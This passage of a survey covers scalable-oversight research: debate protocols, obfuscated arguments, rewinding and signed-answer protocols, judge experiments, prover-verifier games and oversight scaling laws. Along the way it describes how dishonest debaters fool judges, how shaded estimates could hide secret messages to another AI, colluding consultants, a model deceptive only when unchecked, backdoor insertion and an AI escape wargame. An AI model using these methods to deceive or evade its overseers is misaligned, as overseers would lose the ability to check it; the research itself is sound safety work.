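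In a variant called cross-examination, Alice writes out all her work, Bob points to one wrong step, and the judge looks only there. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits if a circuit of s logic gates can do the computation. For about a million gates that is 23 bits: 20 for the position Bob names, one for Alice's value at that gate and two for the values that feed into it. The judge can't read many fewer, because a procedure that reads k bits can depend on fewer than 2ᵏ positions in all, and the right answer may depend on every bit of the input. The number of bits doesn't measure how hard each one is to assess. In the caffeine debate, for example, a single bit stands for an expert's verdict on a whole study.

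### What an honest debater has to compute

If a debate protocol assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, the honest debater may need to run a search that no real machine could finish. Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) limits the honest debater's work to about T log T steps for a computation of T steps. The judge asks people a fixed number of questions however large T is, and the judge's own time grows only with log T and the length of a question. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power.

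People answer these questions only during training. Once the model is in use, the debate runs without them, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection.

This version assumes that a given question always gets the same answer. For matters of opinion, the 2024 paper has a second protocol, in which Alice estimates what share of people would say yes. She might say three-quarters of raters would find a methodological flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three-quarters.

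The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the result is to small errors. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kδ. K is low when the result is an average of many opinions. It can be as large as the number of answers when the result depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, and the debate then doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed.

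A fixed number of questions can still be very large. At K = 1, the constants in the proof require about 20 million ratings to settle one objection, because the judge has to detect a discrepancy of one part in 600. Nobody could run the protocol as written, though a more efficient design would presumably need fewer ratings.

The honest debater must also be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a large change to software, that would mean documenting why every part of the code works.

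### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters could avoid this work by splitting up only the parts they disagree about, as in the caffeine example. In 2020, Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people, described a weakness of this approach. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible steps, and neither side can tell which step is wrong.

Her example uses factoring. Let x be the product of two secret primes of 1,024 bits each. Both debaters know that x isn't prime, because fast tests can show this without revealing a factor. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Nine of these claims are true. Bob can't identify the false one without factoring x, so he has to guess, and Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones. Since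 √x has about 308 digits, Bob would have to guess correctly about 308 times in a row to reach the factor. The debate almost certainly ends at a number that doesn't divide x. The judge confirms this, and Alice wins with a false claim.

Bob could win here by showing the judge the fast test, if the rules let him make his own argument, but other false claims may have no quick refutation. Obfuscated arguments also came up unplanned in Barnes's experiments.

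A judge could avoid being fooled by refusing to accept any argument of this kind. But a long honest argument may look exactly the same, because nobody can find a flaw in it either, so the judge would also lose every true claim that rests on such an argument.

### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give Bob an easier job than finding the flaw. He estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. The debate moves on to that subclaim, and in the last round a person decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, and she loses points if she gets its direction wrong.

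For the ten ranges, Bob can predict that exactly one of Alice's claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true while giving no chance at all to the claim that x is prime, and these estimates are consistent. Suppose that the judge could settle the next claim directly. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. On average she gains

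0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She could profit only if she knew where the factor was. The main theorem extends this to many rounds and to any strategy Alice might use. Bob can produce estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth by repeatedly playing copies of her strategy against each other and adjusting his numbers.

An honest Alice wins only if she knows the right answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose 800 of 1,200 studies find that a drug works and Alice argues from the majority. Errors in 200 of the 800, a quarter of them, would overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If her conclusion held only if all 1,200 studies were right, ρ would be 1,200. If her argument isn't stable, the protocol still protects the judge from false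 claims, but it may reject true ones.

The guarantee requires a lot of work from Bob. If the argument has d levels, an honest Alice can count on a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), which is about one four-millionth for ρ = 4 and ten levels. Bob's estimates must be precise enough to keep a dishonest Alice's reward below that. The theorem's bound on his work grows with the inverse square of this precision, which alone contributes a factor of more than 10¹³, and it also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step. These are upper limits, and a trained model might need far less work.

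The July 2026 version also corrects the original theorem, which defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but not persuaded that it solves her problem. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, she writes that the hard part was always recognising the honest arguments among the suspicious ones. The new protocol can't do this for arguments in which every step must hold, such as mathematical proofs. The corrected definition hardly changes that, because a conclusion that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q. The theorem permits this value, but the bound on Bob's work then exceeds the work of checking the whole argument.

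Barnes is more hopeful that obfuscated arguments will turn out to be rare in practice, or that a protocol might identify cases in which the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Irving agreed and wants more experiments with people.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models, ideally with Bob able to see Alice's reasoning, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger. This seriously limits the use of a weaker, trusted model to argue against a stronger one.

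It is also unclear how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that Alice can build one from enough independent pieces of evidence, by a kind of majority vote. But the judge must be able to tell that the evidence is independent, and three studies that look separate might use the same data.

### Doing without the second debater

Debate needs one of the two systems to argue for the truth, and two copies of a model might have the same reason to lie. In July 2026 Chen and colleagues replaced this assumption with one about the task. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Their most efficient protocol for such tasks has three steps:

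1. The prover does the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record.
2. It proves, by Kilian's method, that the program gives the claimed result when it uses the recorded answers. This is now ordinary mathematics, because the answers are just data.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε of the recorded questions at random and asks the person.

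If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. At ε = 5%, checking 40 questions misses all the wrong answers about 13% of the time, and checking 120 misses them about 0.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues also have a version without cryptography, which is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's own work then grows with the size of the computation.

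Many important tasks aren't robust. For example, a single bad clause can ruin a contract. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a lawyer's occasional mistake, but not against a prover that concentrates its lies on one clause. If five lawyers review each of 10,000 clauses, they give 50,000 answers, and three wrong answers about the same clause can hide a problem. The review therefore tolerates only two errors in 50,000. At that value of ε, the verifier would have to ask 50,000 questions, as many as there are answers.

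If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a single question is enough. This could suit a database encoded as a polynomial, but it doesn't suit a person, because a person has no opinion about the points between real cases.

### Rewinding the prover

Unlike a detective questioning a suspect, someone who runs an AI model can erase a question from its memory. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) base a protocol on this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different one. The model answers each question with no record of the others, so it can't adjust its answers to fit together.

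Rewinding the prover replaces the fingerprint. The prover prepares a long encoded proof but doesn't send it. To read a symbol, the verifier returns the prover to the moment when the proof was complete and asks for that symbol. The method uses no cryptography and is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. After reading the program once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, and it puts roughly 1/ε questions to people. The guarantee still requires the task to be robust, and it fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the rewind doesn't reach.

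Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a small image classifier standing in for the person. The classifier judged whether six visible pixels of a handwritten digit looked like, say, a 5, and the program took a majority vote over up to 67 million such judgements. The verifier typically needed only 74 to 80 of these judgements, whatever the size of the program. For the largest programs, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the program directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run.

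The test shows that the code works, but not that the task needed it. Guan and colleagues admit that, for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result without a prover from about as many random samples as it used with one. They also chose images for which the vote was fairly clear, and they did not count the resources used to save and restore the model.

### Answers with a signature

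In the same month, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proposed in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that the oracle sign its answers cryptographically. A doctor, for example, would sign each judgement about an employee's medical records. The AI system can then prove that it holds signed answers to all the questions and that they support its conclusion. The employer can check this proof quickly without seeing the records. The method works without a second debater, even if the task isn't robust.

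Someone has to keep the signing key safe and sign only genuine answers. The scheme saves the employer's time but not the doctor's, because the AI system needs a signed answer to every question. It helps least when human judgement is scarce.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures, no protocol can keep the data private for every such task, even if the verifier takes as long as the original computation. This applies to debate too. In their simplified example, a company claims to have a molecule that passes a series of laboratory tests. To ask the laboratory about the molecule, a buyer would have to learn its secret structure.

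### True arguments with a second purpose

Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, the debaters decide what else the judge learns during the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate, so a debater could choose a set that also serves some other aim.

In the 2024 protocol for matters of opinion, the judge accepts Alice's estimates if they are close enough to the truth, so she can shade them slightly up or down to signal a fact unrelated to the debate. The information she can pass on grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shading. If she halves the shading to be safer, she needs four times as many rounds to pass on the same amount.

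The proposed remedy is for Bob to also look for small errors that persist in one direction over a series of rounds. This gives the judge more work and stops only this way of passing information. The analysis measures how much information the transcript contains, whether or not the judge notices it, so it applies more directly to secret messages to another AI system than to attempts to manipulate the judge.

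### A person as the verifier

In all these protocols, a program follows the verifier's instructions perfectly and people only answer questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who questions a language model and may make mistakes when checking its replies. The person accepts the model's claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after the first failure or when time runs out.

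Suppose the model claims that C is the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B. The person can pick a random column v of zeros and ones and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. A wrong C fails this test at least half the time, so it passes five tests with a probability of at most about 3%. Now suppose a slip makes a correct C fail 1% of tests. It then passes five tests 95% of the time but twenty tests only 82% of the time. With more tests, the person accepts fewer false claims but also rejects more true ones.

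Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error that hold whatever the model outputs, provided someone supplies figures for how often each check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Nobody knows either figure for a loose argument about policy. The method also depends on how good the checks are. For a conference schedule with 20 requirements and one conflict, it would take 59 random checks to bring the risk of missing the conflict below 5%, so it would be easier to go through all 20.

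The table compares the protocols. T is the number of steps in the computation, n the length of the input and m the length of the output.

| Method | Source | Main assumptions | Questions to people | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | one debater argues for the truth and can write out the full argument | a fixed number | about T log T steps for the honest debater |
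| Prover–estimator debate | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | similar debaters, stable argument | one, in the last round | possibly very large for the estimator |
| Single prover with a fingerprint | Chen and colleagues | robust task, secure cryptography | about 1/ε | about n + 1/ε for the verifier |
| Single prover, polynomial oracle | Chen and colleagues | low-degree oracle, secure cryptography | one | about n for the verifier |
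| Rewinding | Guan and colleagues | robust task, no memory outside the saved state | about 1/ε | about n + m + 1/ε for the verifier, about T for the prover |
| Signed answers | Chiesa and colleagues | honest signer, secure cryptography | all of them, answered by the signer | a short check for the verifier |
| Debate with a check for shading | Holland and colleagues | as for doubly-efficient debate | more than in the original | extra work for the judge |
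| Deliberation | Zhang and colleagues | known error rates for each check | none, but the person does every check | depends on the error rates |

### When people are wrong in the same way

Zhang and colleagues note that human judgements define what is correct in the theorems about debate and single provers. If the judge in the caffeine debate had overlooked the flaw in study 4, Alice would have won with her false count. Over many such debates, training would teach Bob to stop objecting to studies with that kind of flaw.

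Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. If five raters each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and adding more raters like them doesn't help.

A robust task can also withstand some shared errors. Suppose the result stays correct with up to 10% wrong answers, and people are wrong about 4% of the questions. The prover can then falsify another 6%, so the verifier should ask about 34 random questions instead of 20. This works if the program fixes the questions in advance. In a debate, Alice chooses how to split the problem and can steer towards questions that people tend to get wrong, so their error rate on those questions may be higher than 4%.

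Charlie Steiner raised a similar objection to prover–estimator debate in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Suppose people tend to believe claims that sound positive and doubt ones that sound negative. Bob could try to predict these biased judgements, but they needn't be consistent with one another. Alice could word her subclaims so that Bob has to contradict either the judge or himself, and she would collect a reward either way.

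Irving called this a big issue. He sees debate as a fast way to get the result of a much longer process in which people examine every branch of an argument. If shared biases would lead that process to a dangerous answer, a perfect debate would reach it too. He thinks some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error, and he hopes for more work on them. The 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate had already raised the question of whether debate could cope with an oracle that is wrong on a limited set of questions or on a random set. Robust tasks partly address the case of a limited set.

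Zhang and colleagues quantify human error and include it in the guarantee. The figure has to hold whatever the model said earlier in the conversation, including anything meant to mislead. An experimenter could measure how often people make mistakes when comparing two entries in a schedule, but it would be much harder to measure how often experts approve a flawed plan for making AI systems safe. Irving says that many organisations intend to use scalable oversight on automated safety research, where people like to believe that a new scheme might work.

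## Measuring how accurate weaker judges are

The theorems about debate assume evenly matched debaters and a judge whose opinions are right. Only experiments can show how well real people and models judge. To run them, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge can't.

### The standard experiment

An experimenter gives the judge a question with two possible answers, one of them right. A stronger system argues for one or both, and the judge picks one. The experimenter then compares the judge's accuracy with that of a judge who gets no help and one who has all the information the stronger system has. If the unaided judge is right 50% of the time, the fully informed judge 90% and the assisted judge 80%, the assistance has closed three-quarters of the gap.

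In debate, two copies of the stronger system argue for opposite answers. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. This makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. It is also a worst-case version of a common way to train chatbots, in which people reward the answers that convince them.

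The size and kind of the gap between judge and system matter. If the judge is as capable as the debaters, the experiment shows little about oversight, and if the judge can't follow the arguments, no method will help. The simplest way to create a gap is to hide something from the judge, such as the story that the questions are about. But a far stronger system would also reason better than its judge. Quoting a hidden passage gives the judge the missing information, but a judge who lacks the skill to follow the argument may still not understand it.

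These experiments use questions with known answers, so a judge's accuracy may not carry over to questions that nobody can settle. A system might also behave well on test questions and differently on real ones. High average accuracy does not establish soundness, because a judge who is right 88% of the time might be wrong every time about one kind of question, and training would reward a system for finding that kind.

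### Debate experiments before 2025

Early experiments used human debaters as stand-ins for strong AI systems. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue over questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations, which could reveal at most about 2% of an average story per round. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

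The judges had to give a probability for each answer. They scored log₂ p points, where p was the probability they assigned to the right answer, and lost 0.05 points for each extra round. A judge who stopped at 90% after two extra rounds scored −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. Judges therefore did better by admitting doubt and by stopping when another round seemed unlikely to help.

The judges' mistakes suggest that stronger systems might make debate more reliable and consultancy less so. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which should happen less often as debaters improve. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which better consultants would presumably do more often. But when Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better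 than consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger experiment with the same kind of stories and found a clear benefit from AI debaters. Human judges were right 60% of the time alone, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time under the same conditions, and a model that could read the story scored 92.5%. Debate thus closed about 62% of the gap between model judges working alone and the model that could read the story, while consultancy closed about 13%.

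Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. This made judges of the debates more accurate, because it helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than it helped the opponent, whereas making consultants more persuasive made judges less accurate.

These results depended heavily on the story being hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering alone. The weakest judge did better alone, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters.

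In ordinary consultancy, the consultant is told to defend the wrong answer half the time, which wouldn't happen in real use. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. On text questions with no hidden information, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, and judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge who always agreed with it would be 84% accurate but would reward all of its mistakes. In debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one. For training, this result is stronger evidence for debate than its lead over ordinary consultancy.

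### People and models as judges in 2025 and 2026

Judges in the story experiments began with no opinion because the stories were fiction, but people judging real claims often already have one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

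Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people judging claims about ten little-known technologies. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged at about 50%. Guessing at random would give 50%, so judges ended the debates only 7.6 percentage points above chance.

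Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues let groups vote after a debate and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. Individual judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, so an overseer could gain accuracy by withholding judgement when confidence is lower.

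Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When models judge as a panel, adding copies of one model is a poor substitute for using judges with different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues instructed some panel members to hold a true belief and others a false one, and had the panel discuss each debate. In panels of seven copies of the same model, members in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

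Some weak judges may do better if the two systems cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two consultants work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the agreement they reach. With one pair of consultants, this beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for two groups of stronger judges. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find it easier to check an agreement than to decide between two sophisticated opponents. But if the consultants share a mistake or are colluding, they have no disagreement to resolve, whereas debate at least gives one of them a reason to object.

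In all these experiments, researchers told the models to debate but didn't train them to win. Developers had trained the models to be honest, which may handicap whichever copy has to defend the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that used debate for training. In one, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. The other compared debate with ordinary training on an AI system's feedback, and gives the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

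### Training solutions to be easy to check

A different approach is to train the stronger system to write solutions that a weaker one can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model at OpenAI only to get the right answers to grade-school maths problems. The model became accurate, but its solutions eventually grew largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution did worse on these than on its earlier ones.

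The team then trained a prover against a small verifier in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover gets one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

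Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people found its solutions easier to judge, although it hadn't been trained on their opinions. It remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't do the checking at all, while a very similar one makes mistakes the prover can easily predict. They can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused these failures.

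The same training also produced a sneaky prover whose errors became harder for people to spot, though Kirchner and colleagues say the human study that found this may be flawed. The method also needs known correct answers, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct.

In these games the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the verifier learn to ask questions. One test used networks of about ten points and resembled the network problem from the section on interactive proofs. A simple strategy is to pick a point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that could question a single prover became nearly perfect. Those that could only read one message did not improve. Those with two provers did not improve either, because having two provers made the strategy harder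 to learn.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a program matched its description, with help from the stronger GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of that gain may be due to a poor baseline, because the lone verifier rejected too many programs and its training made this worse. It improved a great deal when Hammond and Adam-Day corrected the training method.

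They also ran each verifier ten times on every program and counted the programs it got wrong every time. This count is closer to soundness than average accuracy, because it finds programs on which a verifier reliably fails. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and the two-prover protocol did best.

Zhang and colleagues got less encouraging results from simulations in which one model, the verifier, questioned another about hard science problems. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models, but not for others.

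### Naming the flaw

A judge can be right to reject an argument but give the wrong reason. Most experiments count this as a success, but the same judge may fail in cases where that reason leads to the wrong verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions in which experts marked the errors, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Models had to decide whether each solution was flawed and, if so, explain what was wrong.

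Models that were similarly good at deciding whether a solution was flawed could differ widely at naming the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at the first task but worse at the second. The best model on this dataset named the first error in 69% of flawed solutions. In medicine, the best model identified 80% of the errors, while a single clinician identified 34%.

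The hardest cases were arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model correctly explained the error in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. An experiment that scored only verdicts would count all of these arguments as correct. Ambiguity may explain some of the low scores, since the experts often disagreed with each other. Recchia and colleagues also used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions of an error matched, and it may have favoured some ways of describing errors. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

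*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critiques written by models have helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, but that the models sometimes report problems that don't exist. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment that split up arguments so that each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that the combined verdict was unreliable.

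### How success depends on the capability gap

A single accuracy figure can't show what will happen when the stronger system improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, which chess uses to predict results. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

At equal ratings this is 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

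The researchers gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight, and compared these with its general rating on the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard. They used four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly killing them off.
- In Debate, the judge tries to choose the right answer while two debaters argue.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious change in a program and another inspects it.
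- In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from its company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the outcome.

More capable judges did better at Debate, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though they didn't hide them any better.

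Engels and colleagues then estimated the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The method succeeds only if every step does. For a total gap of 400 points in general rating, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Larger gaps lower the estimates further, with Debate levelling off at about 50%.

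These are extrapolations, because no two models in the study were 400 points apart. Their general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377. The Debate results are also based on only 20 questions from each of four datasets.

The theory behind the estimates is easier to see in a simplified game where each point of general rating adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Let g be the gap in general rating and n the number of equal steps. Let h be the advantage that evading has over overseeing when both models are equally capable. The chance that all the steps succeed is

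[1 + 10^((h + g/n)/400)]^(−n).

Suppose the game strongly favours the overseer, with h = −400. The formula then gives:

| Gap in general rating | Success with one step | Best number of steps | Success with that many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 50% | 2 | 58% |
| 800 | 9% | 4 | 33% |
| 1,200 | 1% | 6 | 19% |

Smaller steps help a lot when the gap is large, but each added step raises the chance that at least one will fail. If the game favours the evader, a single step is best, and the odds of success are poor. The calculation also assumes that a model that loses the game becomes a trustworthy overseer. If a deceptive model gets through one step, it could help the next model through, making later steps much less reliable than the formula implies.

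### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Debate is meant to improve the judge's verdicts. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers instead train the strong model on the judge's imperfect verdicts, hoping that it will learn what the judge meant and not copy the judge's mistakes. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a small model as the teacher and a large one as the student.

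"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained strong student models on labels from weaker teacher models and measured how much of the performance gap the students recovered. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 90% when trained on correct labels and 80% when trained on the teacher's, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap. With labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, provided that the training also reinforced its own confident answers. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training on the weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

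A student can outperform its teacher because it already has most of the relevant knowledge and uses the labels mainly to work out which task to do. Random mistakes in the labels tend to cancel out, but a capable student may learn systematic ones. For example, if the teacher always prefers flattering answers, the labels fit "flatter the teacher" better than "give the best answer", so the student may learn to flatter.

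Some alignment researchers argue that weak-to-strong generalization can never pass the kind of adversarial test that oversight methods such as debate might pass. A red team can test a debate protocol by replacing the strong system with one that tries to mislead the judge, and a good protocol may still catch it. For weak-to-strong generalization, the red team can supply a student that gives the answer the teacher wants whenever the teacher could notice a problem, and a harmful answer otherwise. This student looks honest on everything the teacher can evaluate, so training on the teacher's labels can't correct it. They conclude that every version of the method fails the test.

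The argument seems right about what such a test would find, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a student. The method could still help with a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone. Without an adversarial test, the evidence for the method comes from models that happened to generalize well, and a more capable model may not do so.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches, for example by using debate to improve the labels before training the student on them. Another suggestion is to train systems on difficult subjects where experts can check the work, such as designing secure cryptography, and hope that good behaviour carries over to safety research. Experimenters can measure the judges' accuracy on those subjects, but a deceptive system could probably distinguish them from subjects where nobody can check the work.

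### Consistency checks

A judge without an answer key can ask related questions and look for answers that can't all be right. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tried this on systems including a chess engine that plays far better than any person. The engine sometimes gave different winning chances to positions that are equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse in some later years, which is impossible for a record. A contradiction like this proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

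Paleka and other colleagues later measured the size of a contradiction by how much a trader could earn from it. For example, a system might assign a 60% chance to a law passing and a 55% chance to it not passing. A trader who sells a one-dollar bet on each outcome at those prices collects $1.15 and pays out $1, for a profit of 15 cents whatever happens. The researchers found that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. This makes consistency a useful early signal of accuracy when outcomes are years away.

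However, a system can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a system assigns a 50% chance to a fair die landing on six and 10% to each other number. It then gives a 70% chance to an even number and 30% to an odd one. These probabilities add up correctly, so no trader can make a guaranteed profit from them, but both should be 50%. Similarly, a chess engine that gave every position a 50% chance of winning would pass every test that compares equivalent positions.

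The link between consistency and accuracy may also weaken if developers train systems to pass the checks. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used coherence as a training signal. They searched for labels that a model could predict from one another and that didn't contradict each other, then trained the model on them. On some standard tasks this worked about as well as training on correct labels. But the search can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model, so the most coherent set of labels isn't guaranteed to be the true one.

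### Peer prediction

A judge who can't assess any of the answers can ask each expert to predict what the others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen explain the idea in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many full turns does it make?

Most people would say 3, because the large circle's circumference is three times the small one's. The right answer is 4. The centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 4, a distance of 8π, and the small circle makes one turn for every 2π that its centre travels. (The puzzle appeared in the American college admission test, the SAT, in 1982, and the person who set it got the answer wrong. An experiment that relied on that answer key would have marked the best judges as mistaken.)

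Suppose Alice answers 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3. Bob answers 3 and expects Alice to say the same. Only Alice predicted the other's answer correctly. Under the rule, a judge who knows no geometry can rate her as the better expert, because someone who knows more can work out what a less informed person would say, but not the other way round.

Now suppose Alice answers 5 because she has made a mistake of her own, but still knows that most people say 3. Her predictions are as good as before, so the rule again rates her above Bob. Anyone who knows the common view and rejects it will score well, with or without a good reason. The rule's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that everyone is honest, starts from the same beliefs and updates them perfectly on the evidence.

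Rewarding Alice both for predicting others and for being hard to predict creates another problem, because she can predict honestly and give random answers to the puzzle. Qiu and colleagues therefore describe a version in which the experts report only their answers and reasons. A third party, Carol, reads Alice's report and estimates the probability that Bob would give the report he gave. Alice's score is that probability, so she does well by sharing information that also shaped Bob's answer.

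In this version, a shared mistake can score well. Suppose the right answer is 4, but Alice, Bob and most of their colleagues say 3. After reading any one of their reports, Carol gives a 95% chance that another colleague will say 3, so each of them scores about 0.95. If only Dana answers 4, her report may lower Carol's estimate to, say, 60%, and Dana gets the lowest score.

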